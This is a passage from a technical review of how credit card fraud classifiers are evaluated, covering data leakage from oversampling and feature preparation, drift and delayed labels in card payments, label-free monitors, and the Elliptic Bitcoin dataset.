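Hayat and Magnier attribute the high scores to leakage, but the false-positive rates suggest that leakage is only part of the explanation. The correctly tested network has half the precision of the 16-neuron one, yet it raises a fifth as many false alarms per genuine payment. Its precision is lower because frauds make up 0.17% of its test set, compared with 50% of the other's. At the natural fraud rate, the 16-neuron network would have a precision of about 18%, even if its reported recall were accurate.

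An experiment by Popova and Gardi (2025), in a paper also called *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, helps separate the two effects. They split the same dataset before oversampling the training part, then scored each model on two test sets, one balanced with SMOTE (apparently separately from the training part) and one untouched. For XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many small decision trees, recall was 88.9% on the balanced set and 86.2% on the untouched one, while precision fell from 99.2% to 16.5%. The false-positive rate works out at about 0.75% on both sets, so the change in the fraud rate explains the drop in precision without any leakage.

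Popova and Gardi's results cast doubt on Hayat and Magnier's conclusion that leakage explains the 97.6% precision and 93.9% recall of their network without a hidden layer. That network is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Popova and Gardi's logistic regression, trained without the leak, had 97.4% precision and 88.3% recall on the balanced set. The difference in recall could be chance, since the 88.3% figure is based on only 123 real frauds. Leakage probably did matter for Hayat and Magnier's 16-neuron network, which had 99.9% recall, since Popova and Gardi's somewhat larger network reached only 85% on their balanced set.

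### Before and after on the same data

Roy cites Kabane (2024), in *Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance*, as a controlled comparison of oversampling before and after the split on the card data. It isn't quite one. Kabane ran only the "after" experiments and took the "before" scores from a 2021 paper by Abdulghani, Uçan and Alheeti, which is also in Hayat and Magnier's audit. Both used XGBoost with SMOTE, but with different settings:

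| | SMOTE before split (2021 paper) | SMOTE after split (Kabane) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.969% | 99.95% |
| Precision | 99.938% | 93.0% |
| Recall | 100% | 92.5% |
| F1 | 99.969% | 92.56% |

Accuracy barely changes, while recall and precision each fall by about seven points. The falls for frauds alone are probably about twice as large, because Kabane's figures seem to be averages over frauds and genuine payments, with the genuine class scoring close to 100%. Precision and recall for frauds alone would imply an accuracy of nearly 99.98%, whereas the reported 99.95% is consistent with averages. If so, recall on frauds was about 85% and precision about 86%. Kabane's own code also scales the amount and time of each payment before splitting the data, which is a minor leak.

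Roy's experiment is properly controlled, though it concerns customers who leave a telephone company. Roy trained ten kinds of classifier on 15 random splits, changing only the order of the steps and the method of handling class imbalance. Applying SMOTE, which adds artificial cases of the rarer class, before the split instead of after it raised the average F1 from 0.58 to 0.84. When Roy gave the rarer class more weight instead, the order made no difference.

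Part of that rise also comes from balancing the test set. Roy's average accuracy and F1 imply a recall of about 60% and a false-positive rate of about 17%. Those rates would give an F1 of about 0.68 on a balanced test set. The other 16 points come from the near-copies and from test cases that are artificial.

Leakage inflates the scores of flexible models most because they can memorise small regions of the data. In Roy's experiment, it raised F1 by 15 points for logistic regression and by 30 for a neural network. *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* gives a starker example from text classification, in which the researchers cut posts into pieces and oversampled them before splitting the data into training and test sets. XGBoost then had an F1 averaged across classes of 0.960, compared with 0.686 for logistic regression. When the data was split first,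 the scores were 0.670 and 0.658. A leaky test can therefore lead a team to choose a more complicated model that is hardly better than a simple one.

### Why two days of data cannot show drift

Hayat and Magnier also criticise the field for seldom splitting payments by time. The criticism is fair in general, but a time split would not help much with this dataset, which covers only two days. A random split puts payments from both days in both the training and test sets. Training on the first day and testing on the second would avoid that, but a one-day gap is far too short for most changes in fraud to become visible.

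A serious decline in recall, such as five points a month, is only about 0.17 points a day. Measuring recall on the second day to within 0.17 points would take roughly 250,000 frauds, and the dataset has 492 over both days. A larger difference between the days could come from the day of the week or from one busy gang, and there is no third day to check against. Even a score free of leakage therefore covers only two days in September 2013 and can't show how quickly the classifier would get worse.

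### Scaling and choosing features on all the data

Developers often prepare the features before splitting. How much this matters depends mainly on whether the preparation uses the labels. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made 600 paired comparisons on eight small datasets, none about fraud, and measured how far each mistake raised AUC:

| Mistake | Average rise in AUC (points) |
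|---|---|
| Replacing categories by average outcomes from all the data | 2.42 |
| Selecting features with all the labels | 1.93 |
| Copying a fifth of the test cases into training | 1.52 |
| Scaling with averages from all the data | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.11 |

Scaling only shifts and stretches each feature, and a few extra payments hardly change the average. Roy found no effect from scaling. Selecting features is riskier because, among hundreds of useless features, a few will match the test labels by luck. A developer who uses those labels to choose features will keep these few, and they will then seem to work on the test set.

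The first row of the table concerns target encoding, which replaces a category such as a shop with the fraud rate observed there. Suppose a shop appears twice in the data, once in training as a genuine payment and once in the test set as a fraud. Its fraud rate is zero in the training data but 50% in all the data, so using the rate from all the data reveals much of the test answer. Sharma tested this with a random category that carried no real information. With logistic regression, AUC rose by 5.9 points when each category had about two cases and by 0.6 points when it had fifty. The leak is therefore largest for small shops and individual cards, which have few cases each.

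### One stolen card on both sides of the split

Suppose a thief makes four payments with one stolen card, and the developer randomly assigns 20% of all payments to the test set. If one of the four is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. The classifier may therefore have already learned that this card's combination of billing area, device and email provider indicates fraud.

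This knowledge is of little use in deployment, because the bank usually blocks a card after confirming a fraud on it. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of frauds on cards that had a fraud in the training data and 60% of frauds on other cards. If 80% of the test frauds are on cards that had a fraud in the training data, measured recall is 88%, but live recall will be closer to 60%.

The usual remedy is to put all payments from one card in either the training set or the test set. The 2013 dataset has no card identifier, so outside researchers cannot do this or find out how many cards its 492 frauds came from. A larger public dataset, from the 2019 IEEE-CIS competition, has 590,540 online payments and a card field with 13,553 different values. According to *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026), the median value appears on four payments in the training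 part and the most common on 14,932. That value can hardly be one person's card. *Posterior Regimes and Latent Deception* (2026) splits the data by this field but describes it as only a proxy for the customer.

There seems to be no published measurement of how much fraud classifiers' test scores are inflated when the same cards appear in both training and test data. In other fields, the effect of having the same people in both sets ranges from small to very large. *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* cites a study of brain scans in which splitting by image instead of by patient raised accuracy by 30–50%. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors of false answers by language models on questions about scientists, with several questions per person. When questions about the same person could appear in both the training and test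 sets, one detector's AUC rose from 0.626 to 0.808, and another's rose only from 0.794 to 0.819. The method of averaging the tests also changed, so shared people may not explain the whole rise.

Splitting by card can also be too strict. Most genuine customers in deployment have bought something before, so a test with only unknown cards may overstate the false alarm rate. A fairer test would keep returning customers and remove only cards that had a fraud in the training data.

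Splitting the data by card can still put the same fraud campaign in both the training and test sets, because one gang uses many cards in the same way. Phishing datasets have a similar problem because criminals build many fake websites that steal passwords from one kit. *PhreshPhish* (2025) drops test sites that are too similar to any training site. Doing the same with fraud data would give a useful lower estimate of performance, but some campaigns continue after launch, and catching them should count. A fraud team could instead keep all the test cases and report recall separately for new and familiar campaigns.

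### Features computed from later events

Suppose a thief uses a card on 3 March, the cardholder disputes the payment on 20 March, and the bank changes the card's status to "blocked". In June a developer exports the March payments and joins each one to the card table. Nearly every fraudulent payment now has the status "blocked", and the classifier learns to rely on it. On live payments the status is still "active" at the moment of decision, so it no longer helps the classifier identify fraud, and the classifier may miss most frauds.

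A less obvious form of leakage occurs when a feature includes information from after the payment being classified. A cardholder's "average spending" may include later payments, and a shop's fraud rate may include disputes that arrived weeks later. Features drawn from a network of transactions can have the same fault. Splitting the data by time does not remove it, because the developer exported the training and test payments on the same day in June, and both contain the later information. The remedy is to recompute each feature using only the information available when the payment arrived.

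### How a team finds leakage

A date audit checks for this last route. For every feature, the team records when its value became known and compares that with the time of the payment. If the live system logs the features it uses, the team can also recompute those features for a sample of old payments and look for values that differ from the log. The team should first check any single feature that separates fraud from genuine payments almost perfectly.

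*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a public archive of time series, offers a workable procedure for finding copies and shared sources. It used a digital fingerprint of every series to find exact duplicates across the split, then checked for people, devices or recording sessions that appeared on both sides. It marked each split as leaking, clean or unknown. For shared cards in the 2013 dataset, the right label is "unknown". If a dataset includes card or customer numbers, a team can score the same type of model on a random split and on a split by card. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the model is recognising cards, although it may also reflect the loss of returning customers from the test set.

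A team can also check for leakage by adding a meaningless feature, like Sharma's random category, to its own data and running the whole procedure, including target encoding and feature selection. If the held-out score reliably improves over repeated runs, test labels are reaching the model somewhere in the procedure.

Near-perfect scores are suspicious, and simple arithmetic can sometimes show that something is wrong. The 2013 dataset has 492 frauds, so a classifier that misses even one has a recall of at most 491/492 = 99.8%. A recall of 99.9% is therefore impossible in any single test on the real frauds. Precision has a similar limit, because one false alarm among 493 flagged payments lowers it to 99.8%. The 99.938% that Kabane quotes must come from a test set with artificial or duplicated frauds. Scores like these still appear in papers without comment. For example, the survey table in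 *Enhancing credit card fraud detection with a hybrid approach* includes a model on this dataset whose correlation between predicted and true labels rose from 0.339 to 0.998 after changes that included oversampling.

*Hybrid feature selection framework for enhanced credit card fraud detection* lists published F1 scores for this dataset, most of them between 0.78 and 0.93. That range is a rough yardstick, but a score within it can still be inflated, since some of those studies may also have leaks.

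Leakage can also occur before anyone splits the data, if a model has already been trained on a public dataset that includes the test cases. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found all 753 rows of one test dataset, labels included, in the training data of language models built to handle tables. The 2013 card data have been online for years, so a model of this kind may have been trained on them too. A bank should test such a model on payments it has never published.

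## Drift and late labels in card payments

Even without leakage, a held-out score can poorly predict performance in use, because payments change after the test and the labels a classifier needs to keep up with them arrive late. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured both effects in the same work that described the five layers of control. Their industrial partner supplied 76.6 million online payments by European cardholders from two periods, September 2013 to January 2014 (0.19% fraud) and August 2014 to May 2015 (0.24% fraud). These payments are more than ten years old, so the results are a historical reference, but none of the newer studies below repeats the experiment.

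### When the labels arrive

Label delay, also called verification latency, is the time between a payment and when the company learns its true label. Labels reach the company by a fast route and a slow one.

The fast route is investigator feedback, the verdicts that investigators reach by phoning cardholders. They usually go through all the recent payments on a suspicious card, so one call can label several payments. The slow route is the wait for disputes, after which every undisputed payment counts as genuine. (Payments that the bank blocks get no label by either route, which is a separate problem.)

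With a seven-day delay, the company has a full and representative set of labels for payments that are at least a week old. For the past week it has only the feedback, which is unrepresentative because it covers cards that the classifier already found suspicious and contains far more than 0.2% fraud.

### Measuring success by cards

The partner agreed that investigators could check about 100 cards a day for the classifier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore ranked each day's payments by score and counted how many of the 100 highest-ranked cards had really suffered a fraud. They call this share the card precision:

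$$CP_k = \frac{\text{fraudulent cards among the } k \text{ cards checked}}{k}$$

Card precision is the share of checked cards that are fraudulent, with several frauds on one card counted once. If 40 of the 100 checked cards are fraudulent, card precision is 0.40. It cannot reach 1 on a day when fewer than 100 cards have fraud. If only 50 do, the maximum is 0.50, and finding 40 of them achieves 80% of that maximum.

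Card precision rises and falls with the amount of fraud. The classifiers that the study followed over time did best in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and poorly in October 2014, the month with the fewest. A drop in card precision therefore doesn't by itself show that a classifier has got worse. Comparing two classifiers on the same days avoids the problem.

All the classifiers were random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. Each of the 100 trees was trained on all the frauds in the training period and about as many randomly chosen genuine payments. The researchers withheld the card number from the classifiers to limit leakage.

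### What a week's delay costs

The main experiment compared five ways of using the labels, with a delay of seven days:

| Training data | Card precision, 2014–15 | Card precision, 2013 | AUC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments of the past week, labelled at once | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Eight days of payments, all at least a week old | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| 15 days of investigator feedback only | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
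| Feedback and delayed labels in one pool | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Separate models for feedback and delayed labels, scores averaged | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.94 |

The first classifier could not exist in practice, because nobody knows the true label of every payment by the end of the day. The two classifiers differ almost only in the age of their labels. In 2014–15, the week's delay meant that the second classifier found five fewer fraudulent cards in every 100 checked, a drop of a sixth.

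A test that lets the classifier train on every payment up to the day before produces results like those in the first row, while a live classifier that relies on delayed labels performs like the second. A random split overstates performance even more, because it puts payments from the test days into the training data.

Part of the five-card gap may be due to leakage. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues kept later payments on cards that a live system would already have blocked, because removing them would have left too few frauds. Their classifiers did not use the card number, but they did use features computed from the card's recent history. Yesterday's labelled frauds may therefore have helped a classifier find today's frauds on the same cards. This would favour every classifier with fresh labels, including those trained on feedback, but the researchers did not measure by how much.

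The feedback-only classifier had the lowest AUC of the five, so a team that chose its model by held-out AUC would have rejected it. But it found more fraudulent cards than the classifier trained on every label. It had learned to rank suspicious payments against each other, which is all that matters when investigators check 100 cards, though it ranked the other payments badly.

Pooling the feedback with the delayed labels wasted the feedback, because eight days of payments in 2014–15 come to about 1.5 million, far more than the feedback from 100 cards a day. Training one model on the feedback and another on the delayed labels, then averaging their scores, worked best in both periods. Equal weights were close to ideal, since even choosing the best weight each day with hindsight improved results only minimally.

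### What drift costs on its own

To measure drift, the researchers trained one classifier on 15 days of payments and never updated it. They compared it with a classifier that retrained every day on 15 days of payments, with labels that arrived 15 days late:

| | Card precision, 2014–15 | Card precision, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All labels at once | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Updated daily, labels 15 days late | 0.24 | 0.24 |
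| Never updated | 0.23 | 0.20 |

(One sentence in the paper has the never-updated classifier ahead, but this is a slip, as its own results show.)

For every 100 cards checked, a classifier that was never updated found on average one fewer fraudulent card than an updated one over ten months of 2014–15, and four fewer over four and a half months of 2013. The difference was consistent enough to pass a significance test, although the researchers acknowledge that neighbouring days are not independent. The effect of drift is small, but these figures are averages over each whole period and the two classifiers started out identical, so the gap was probably larger by the end. If it grew steadily, it would have ended at about twice the average, or two cards per 100 in 2014–15 and eight in 2013.

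In 2014–15, late labels made the classifier miss seven more fraudulent cards, and never updating it raised that number only to eight. Performance fell steeply when the newest labels went from one day old to two weeks old, then hardly at all over the following months. A likely explanation is that much card fraud comes in short bursts, such as one gang's campaign or repeated use of one card, on top of a background that changes slowly. Slow change alone would have caused a steadier decline. A classifier needs fresh labels to catch a burst. After two weeks the burst is over, and a classifier trained on it is little better at detecting current fraud than one trained months earlier.

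The researchers also created sharper changes by joining payments from two non-consecutive months. They made ten such streams and measured how far card precision fell from the first month to the second. The relative loss was 12.5% for the classifier with delayed labels and 7.7% for the one that also used feedback. Starting from a card precision of 0.25, a 12.5% loss means catching about three fewer fraudulent cards a day.

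This test is weaker than the others because a second month with less fraud would also lower card precision, and the study reports no comparison with consecutive months. The difference between the two classifiers is more reliable evidence because both were tested on the same months, and it suggests that feedback helps a classifier adapt.

### Why reweighting the feedback failed

Since feedback contains too many suspicious payments, a standard remedy is to give each training payment a weight that offsets its chance of being there. This is importance weighting. If s = 1 means that a payment is in the feedback, the weight is

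$$w = \frac{P(s=1)}{P(s=1\mid x,y)}$$

If 1% of all payments end up in the feedback, a suspicious payment with a 50% chance of selection gets a weight of 0.02, and an ordinary one with a 0.1% chance gets a weight of 10. The ordinary payment then counts 500 times as much in training as the suspicious one.

With these weights, the card precision of the feedback-only classifier fell from 0.32 to 0.26 in 2014–15 and from 0.32 to 0.25 in 2013. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that investigators see a payment because it looks like fraud, so the weights reduce the influence of the examples that show what fraud looks like. This accounts for the lower card precision, but not for the fall in AUC from 0.87 to 0.85 in 2014–15 and from 0.89 to 0.85 in 2013, since weighting is supposed to improve performance across all payments. Extreme weights may be responsible, because they let a few ordinary payments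 dominate the training. The weighted forest also used a different kind of tree, which could account for some of the loss.

As a check, the researchers replaced the feedback with a random sample of payments above €500, so that selection depended only on the amount. In this case, weighting did improve the classifier. The method can therefore correct for selection that has little to do with how suspicious a payment looks, but investigators choose payments because they look suspicious.

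### Days that differ in a regular cycle

Other studies confirm that payments change but give less reason to think that classifiers decay. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) measured how much Belgian card payments made in shops differed from day to day between March and May 2015. For each pair of the 92 days, they trained a random forest on 20,000 payments from each day to tell which day a payment came from, then tested it on 5,000 others from each. They scored it by the correlation between the predicted and true day, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

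The days fell into four groups that almost matched the calendar: ordinary working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and weekdays in the Easter school holidays. Payments changed a great deal from day to day but kept returning to the same few patterns, which is a different problem from drift that takes them further and further from the training data. A test set that covers several whole weeks averages over most of this cycle, but the public 2013 card data cover only two days, which is too short to do so.

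The forests were trained without fraud labels, so they measured only p(x). To test whether the differences mattered for fraud, Lucas and colleagues added the type of day as a feature to a fraud classifier. They trained it on one week and tested it on the week after next, to allow for a week of label delay. With the feature, average precision over five test weeks rose from 0.199 to 0.204, improving in three weeks and falling in two. Without it, weekly scores ranged from 0.131 to 0.288, so the choice of test week affected the score far more than the added feature did.

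### A public dataset that seemed not to drift

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested the IEEE-CIS payments separately for covariate shift and concept drift. Ozechi used the earliest 60% of payments as the training period and split the rest into four windows, each containing 59,054 payments and covering roughly three weeks.

The inputs had clearly changed. Depending on the window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features differed significantly from the training period on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Many of these changes may be trivial, because with samples this large, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. However, the largest gap in each window was between 16 and 23 points, which is too large to be trivial.

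Ozechi found no concept drift in any window. Part of the evidence is a random forest trained on the first period. Its AUC was one to three points higher in three of the four later windows than in the training period, and 0.4 points lower in the fourth. Ozechi doesn't explain how the forest was scored on the training period, and AUC depends little on the few payments at the top of the ranking. Still, the forest's AUC held up for nearly three months.

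The other part is a conditional test. One classifier tries to tell from the features x whether a payment comes from the training period or the later window. A second classifier does the same with x and the fraud label y. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(\text{later}\mid x,y)}{p(\text{earlier}\mid x,y)} = \frac{p(\text{later}\mid x)}{p(\text{earlier}\mid x)}\times\frac{p(y\mid x,\text{later})}{p(y\mid x,\text{earlier})}$$

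The label adds some information about the period if the chance of fraud given the features has changed, and none if it has not, because the last ratio is then 1. Accuracy was between 0.68 and 0.70 both with and without the label. Ozechi compared the gain from adding the label with the gains from 200 random shufflings and found no significant difference in any window.

The logic is sound, but accuracy is a poor way to measure the gain. Take the earlier example in which 100 frauds begin to imitate ordinary purchases and recall falls from 75% to 25%. Mix 100,000 payments from before the change with 100,000 from after it:

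| | Before | After | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual, fraud | 150 | 50 | before |
| Unusual, genuine | 250 | 250 | either |
| Ordinary, fraud | 50 | 150 | after |
| Ordinary, genuine | 99,550 | 99,550 | either |

A classifier given both the label and whether a payment is unusual gets at most 150 + 250 + 150 + 99,550 = 100,100 payments right. A classifier given only whether a payment is unusual predicts "before" for the unusual ones (400 against 300) and "after" for the ordinary ones (99,700 against 99,600), and also gets 100,100 right. The label therefore adds no accuracy, even though the fraud classifier now misses three quarters of all frauds.

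With hundreds of features, the gain need not be zero, but it will be tiny. Frauds make up 3–4% of these payments, so if the label raised accuracy on the frauds by ten points, overall accuracy would rise by about 0.35 points. That is less than the largest average gain from shuffled data in a window, which was 0.5 points. The test could easily have missed a change that mattered to a fraud team. A similar test on the frauds alone, or one that measured changes in probability instead of correct and incorrect predictions, would have had a better chance of finding it.

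The same study's results for an isolation forest are harder to interpret. This model learns without labels and gives high scores to payments that a few random splits can separate from the rest. Its average precision fell by 46% from the first later window to the last. The drop in the fraud rate, from 4.3% to 3.8%, explains only some of this. Forests retrained on the later windows declined about as much, so outdated training data can't be the main cause. Perhaps the frauds stood out less from other payments by the end. Ozechi attributes the decline to covariate shift on the grounds that tests had ruled out concept drift, but those tests were too weak to rule it out.

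### What retraining gains

If drift does serious harm, companies that retrain often should see large gains, but few publish figures. The best measurement comes from *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, in which Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied 1.1 million transactions over 5.6 years from BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. However, the bank's model classifies client transactions as accepted or refused, not as fraudulent or genuine.

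Labels there take about ten days to arrive, and checks on a new model take another 28 days before it can go live. A new model's most recent training data are therefore about 38 days old when it makes its first decision. Stripe, the payments company, faces a similar gap. In an example from a Stripe talk that InfoQ published, a model's validation data are two months old when the model goes into production.

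Simonetto and colleagues scored the bank's model by the correlation between its predictions and the true labels. With the delays ignored, retraining after every 20,000 transactions instead of every 400,000 raised the score from 0.5616 to 0.5678. Choosing better settings for the model once, at the start, raised it from 0.5616 to 0.5842, a gain nearly four times as large. Retraining on all past data scored slightly lower than retraining on only the latest 400,000 transactions.

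With the best choice of when to retrain, the score was 0.5909 when the researchers ignored the delays and 0.5871 when they included them. They report that ignoring the delays overstates the benefit of retraining by up to 40%. These figures imply that the score would be about 0.578 without retraining, and that the real gain is about 0.01. That gain is small but worth having, since 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions on average.

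Stripe's own accounts describe fast retraining but don't measure its effect. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that a redesign cut training time by more than 85%, to under two hours. It also reports that fraud on Stripe's network has shifted from mainly stolen cards to a mix that includes rapid "card testing" attacks, in which criminals try out many card numbers. *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, a company announcement carried by Finextra, credits upgraded models with reducing fraud by over 25% in early testing without increasing false alarms. The upgrade introduced nightly retraining, but also hundreds of new signals and changes to the algorithms, so the reduction can't be attributed to retraining.

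Retraining also has costs, mainly for checking the new model. In the method from Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a team estimates how badly a model trained at one time will perform at each later time, puts a price on the lost performance, and picks the retraining schedule with the lowest total cost. If each extra fraudulent card found saves €200 and checking a new model costs €5,000, retraining pays for itself after 25 days at the 2014–15 gain of one card a day, or after about six days at the 2013 gain of four cards a day.

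### PRODEM: predicting the classifier's mistakes

A team that can't wait for fraud labels may try to estimate a classifier's performance without them. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes PRODEM, a system from Mastercard researchers that uses a second model to predict when the classifier is wrong. The researchers developed it because fraud labels often take one to six months to arrive, much longer than the delays that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested.

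The deployed classifier is XGBoost, trained on two months of data. The second model, called the meta-model, is a larger neural network trained on the third month. It uses the same features to imitate the classifier's score and estimate the probability that the classifier's decision is wrong. In distillation, a small model is normally trained to imitate a large one. PRODEM reverses this because the deployed classifier has to be fast and easy to interpret, while the meta-model does not.

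In use, PRODEM counts each flagged payment as a false positive if the meta-model's error probability exceeds a threshold, and as a caught fraud otherwise. It sorts unflagged payments into missed frauds and genuine payments in the same way. It then uses these counts to estimate the usual measures and compares them with a baseline. It raises an alarm if the value detection rate, the share of fraudulent money caught, falls below about 75% of its baseline, or if either false positives or false positives per caught fraud increase by more than about 25%.

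Sethi and colleagues tested PRODEM on six further months of data from large card issuers. One dataset had over three million transactions a month, and the other had about five million accounts. On the transaction dataset, 66% of the decisions that the meta-model marked as wrong were wrong, and it found 64% of all wrong decisions. For the better of two simple methods based on the classifier's own uncertainty, the figures were 51% and 48%. PRODEM raised its alarm in month 4 on both datasets, while the other methods raised theirs in month 5 or 6.

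The estimates got the direction of each change right but often not the size:

| Change from month 1 to month 6 | Actual | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions: value detection rate | −55.6% | −34.1% |
| Transactions: false positives | +201% | +170% |
| Accounts: value detection rate | −32.4% | −51.3% |
| Accounts: false positives | +173% | +144% |

PRODEM estimated false positives fairly well. It underestimated the decline in the value detection rate by more than a third on one dataset and overestimated it by more than half on the other. The printed formula for this rate also divides by the total value of true frauds, which is unknown until the labels arrive. The researchers presumably used an estimate instead, but they do not say so.

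The actual changes are much larger than any in the 2013–15 payments. This may be partly because this classifier uses a fixed threshold, which can become badly placed when the scores shift, whereas the earlier study always selected the 100 most suspicious cards. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a badly placed threshold increases either false alarms or missed frauds, and here both increased. Drift in card payments may therefore be small for one company and severe for another, so the 2013–15 figures are not good evidence that drift will be small in another company's portfolio.

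The comparison with other methods is less convincing than it looks. One of them, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the 20 most important features at a 1% significance level, raised its first alarm in month 6. On millions of payments, that test would normally raise an alarm at once. Even in the much smaller IEEE-CIS data, more than half of the features differed significantly in every window. The late alarm therefore suggests that the test was run with unusual settings.

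The experiment also doesn't seem to account for the delay in the meta-model's own labels. The meta-model learns from the third month, so if that month's labels take six months to arrive, it will be ready only when the six test months are over. To raise the alarm in the fourth test month, it would need the labels within about three months.

If 66% of the decisions that the meta-model marks as wrong are in fact wrong, reversing all of them would correct more decisions than it spoiled. For every 1,000 errors the deployed classifier makes, this would correct 640 and introduce about 330, leaving about 690. The meta-model is in effect a better fraud classifier than the deployed one, kept out of production for practical reasons, and PRODEM monitors how often the two disagree. This works only while the meta-model stays accurate. If fraudsters invent a method that neither model has seen, both will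 probably miss it and PRODEM will raise no alarm.

### What monitors without labels miss

Most teams use simpler monitors. A common one in finance is the population stability index. It divides payments into groups and compares each group's old share a with its new share b:

$$PSI = \sum_i (b_i - a_i)\ln\frac{b_i}{a_i}$$

An index value above 0.2 conventionally counts as a significant shift. In the example of the imitators, the share of unusual payments falls from 0.4% to 0.3%, which gives an index of about 0.0003. The threshold is nearly 700 times higher, even though recall has fallen by two thirds. Even a doubling of unusual payments gives only 0.003, because the index hardly changes when the shift is in a group as small as frauds.

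Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, reviewed seven kinds of substitute for labels and tried out three of them on the IEEE-CIS payments: shifts in the scores, shifts in the features and the classifier's uncertainty. The classifier was a deliberately simple one trained on the first 30 days. Solozobov then tampered with five later 30-day windows in different ways and checked whether a combined monitor reacted:

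| Change to the data | F1, window 1 | F1, window 3 | F1, window 5 | Windows in which the monitor reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.142 | – |
| Noise added to three features | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.123 | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as genuine, features unchanged | 0.162 | 0.079 | 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

The last result was certain in advance, because the monitors use only features and scores. It is not evidence about how often real fraud changes in this way. The relabelling also cut the fraud rate to 0.2%, which accounts for part of the fall in F1. The row with the noise is more informative, because it shows that the monitor reacted strongly in the first window to a harmless change.

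*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), a companion study, repeated the exercise on 1.37 million consumer loans over 11 years. Changing only the labels again had no effect on any monitor's reading. Natural changes in the loans also pushed the combined alarm to its maximum in the later windows, even before any tampering, so it could not signal tampering in those windows.

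Another approach estimates the number of frauds from the classifier's own probabilities. If the classifier assigns each of 800 unusual payments a 37.5% chance of fraud, the team expects 300 frauds among them. This assumes that the probabilities are still accurate after the shift, which is what the team needs to check. In the earlier example, the true number could be anywhere from 150 to 551, depending on the kind of shift, but the method would still estimate 300.

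In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) add a formal test to this idea. Their method estimates the chance that each prediction is correct and tests whether average accuracy on new data has stayed within a chosen margin of its held-out value. On satellite images of land use, it reliably detected falls in accuracy of more than three percentage points. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the estimated chances are right without some assumption about how the new data differ. They did not test the method on fraud, where accuracy would be the wrong measure.

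Some of the other substitutes in Solozobov's review, such as customer complaints and early disputes, can detect concept drift because they contain some information about outcomes. If 40% of disputes normally arrive within two weeks, 60 disputes in that time would give an estimate of 150 frauds in total. The estimate will be too low if cardholders take longer to notice the new frauds, and fraudsters have good reason to prefer frauds that take longer to notice.

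Investigators provide some of the missing labels by checking the top 100 cards every day. The team therefore knows its card precision almost immediately, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend this measure for day-to-day monitoring. Missed frauds remain unknown until someone disputes them. Random checks on payments that raised no alert would reveal some sooner, but fraud is so rare among these payments that finding each case would take many calls. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say investigators would ignore requests for random checks, because every call to a probably honest customer leaves a more suspicious card unchecked.

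## A collapse in the fraud rate: the Bitcoin evidence

The card studies mostly found slow drift, or a decline whose cause nobody could isolate. The change is much sharper in a public dataset of Bitcoin transactions, where the fraud rate drops from 11% to under 2% between two snapshots about two weeks apart. Several kinds of classifier fail at the same point. The results by time step suggest that prior shift accounts for only a small part of the failure, although *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) names it as the cause.

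### The Elliptic dataset

Bitcoin's ledger is public, but it lists addresses, which work like account numbers, instead of names. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber et al., 2019) describes a partly labelled sample released by Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The sample has 203,769 transactions and 234,355 links, each showing money flowing from one transaction to the next. Elliptic labelled 4,545 transactions as illicit because the sender belonged to a category such as scams, ransomware or terrorist organisations. It labelled 42,019 as licit and left the rest unlabelled. The fraud rate here is the illicit share of the 46,564 labelled transactions, so it depends on which senders Elliptic could identify.

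The data come in 49 time steps, about two weeks apart. Each step contains transactions made within three hours of each other, and no links connect transactions in different steps. Researchers usually train on steps 1–34, where 11.6% of labelled transactions are illicit, and test on steps 35–49, where 6.5% are.

### How a graph neural network uses the links

A graph neural network scores a transaction from its own features and those of its neighbours, the transactions that send it money or receive money from it. GraphSAGE, the best model of this kind in Maganti's tests, works in layers. Each layer averages the numbers that describe the neighbours, puts the average next to the transaction's own numbers, and computes a new description from both:

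$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\left(W\,[\,h_v,\ \text{mean of } h_u \text{ over neighbours } u\,]\right)$$

W contains weights that the network learns, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Suppose a single number measures how suspicious a transaction looks. If an illicit transaction scores 0.9 and its three neighbours score 0, 0.1 and 0.2, a layer that gave equal weight to the transaction's score and the average of its neighbours' scores would produce 0.5. Averaging therefore helps when criminals mostly deal with each other and can hurt when their neighbours are mostly legitimate.

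There are two ways to train such a network. Inductive training uses only the transactions and links from steps 1–34. Transductive training also uses those from the test period, but without their labels. A live system can't do this, because future transactions don't exist yet. Transductive training is therefore a form of leakage, and one would expect it to raise the score.

### The random forest beat every graph model

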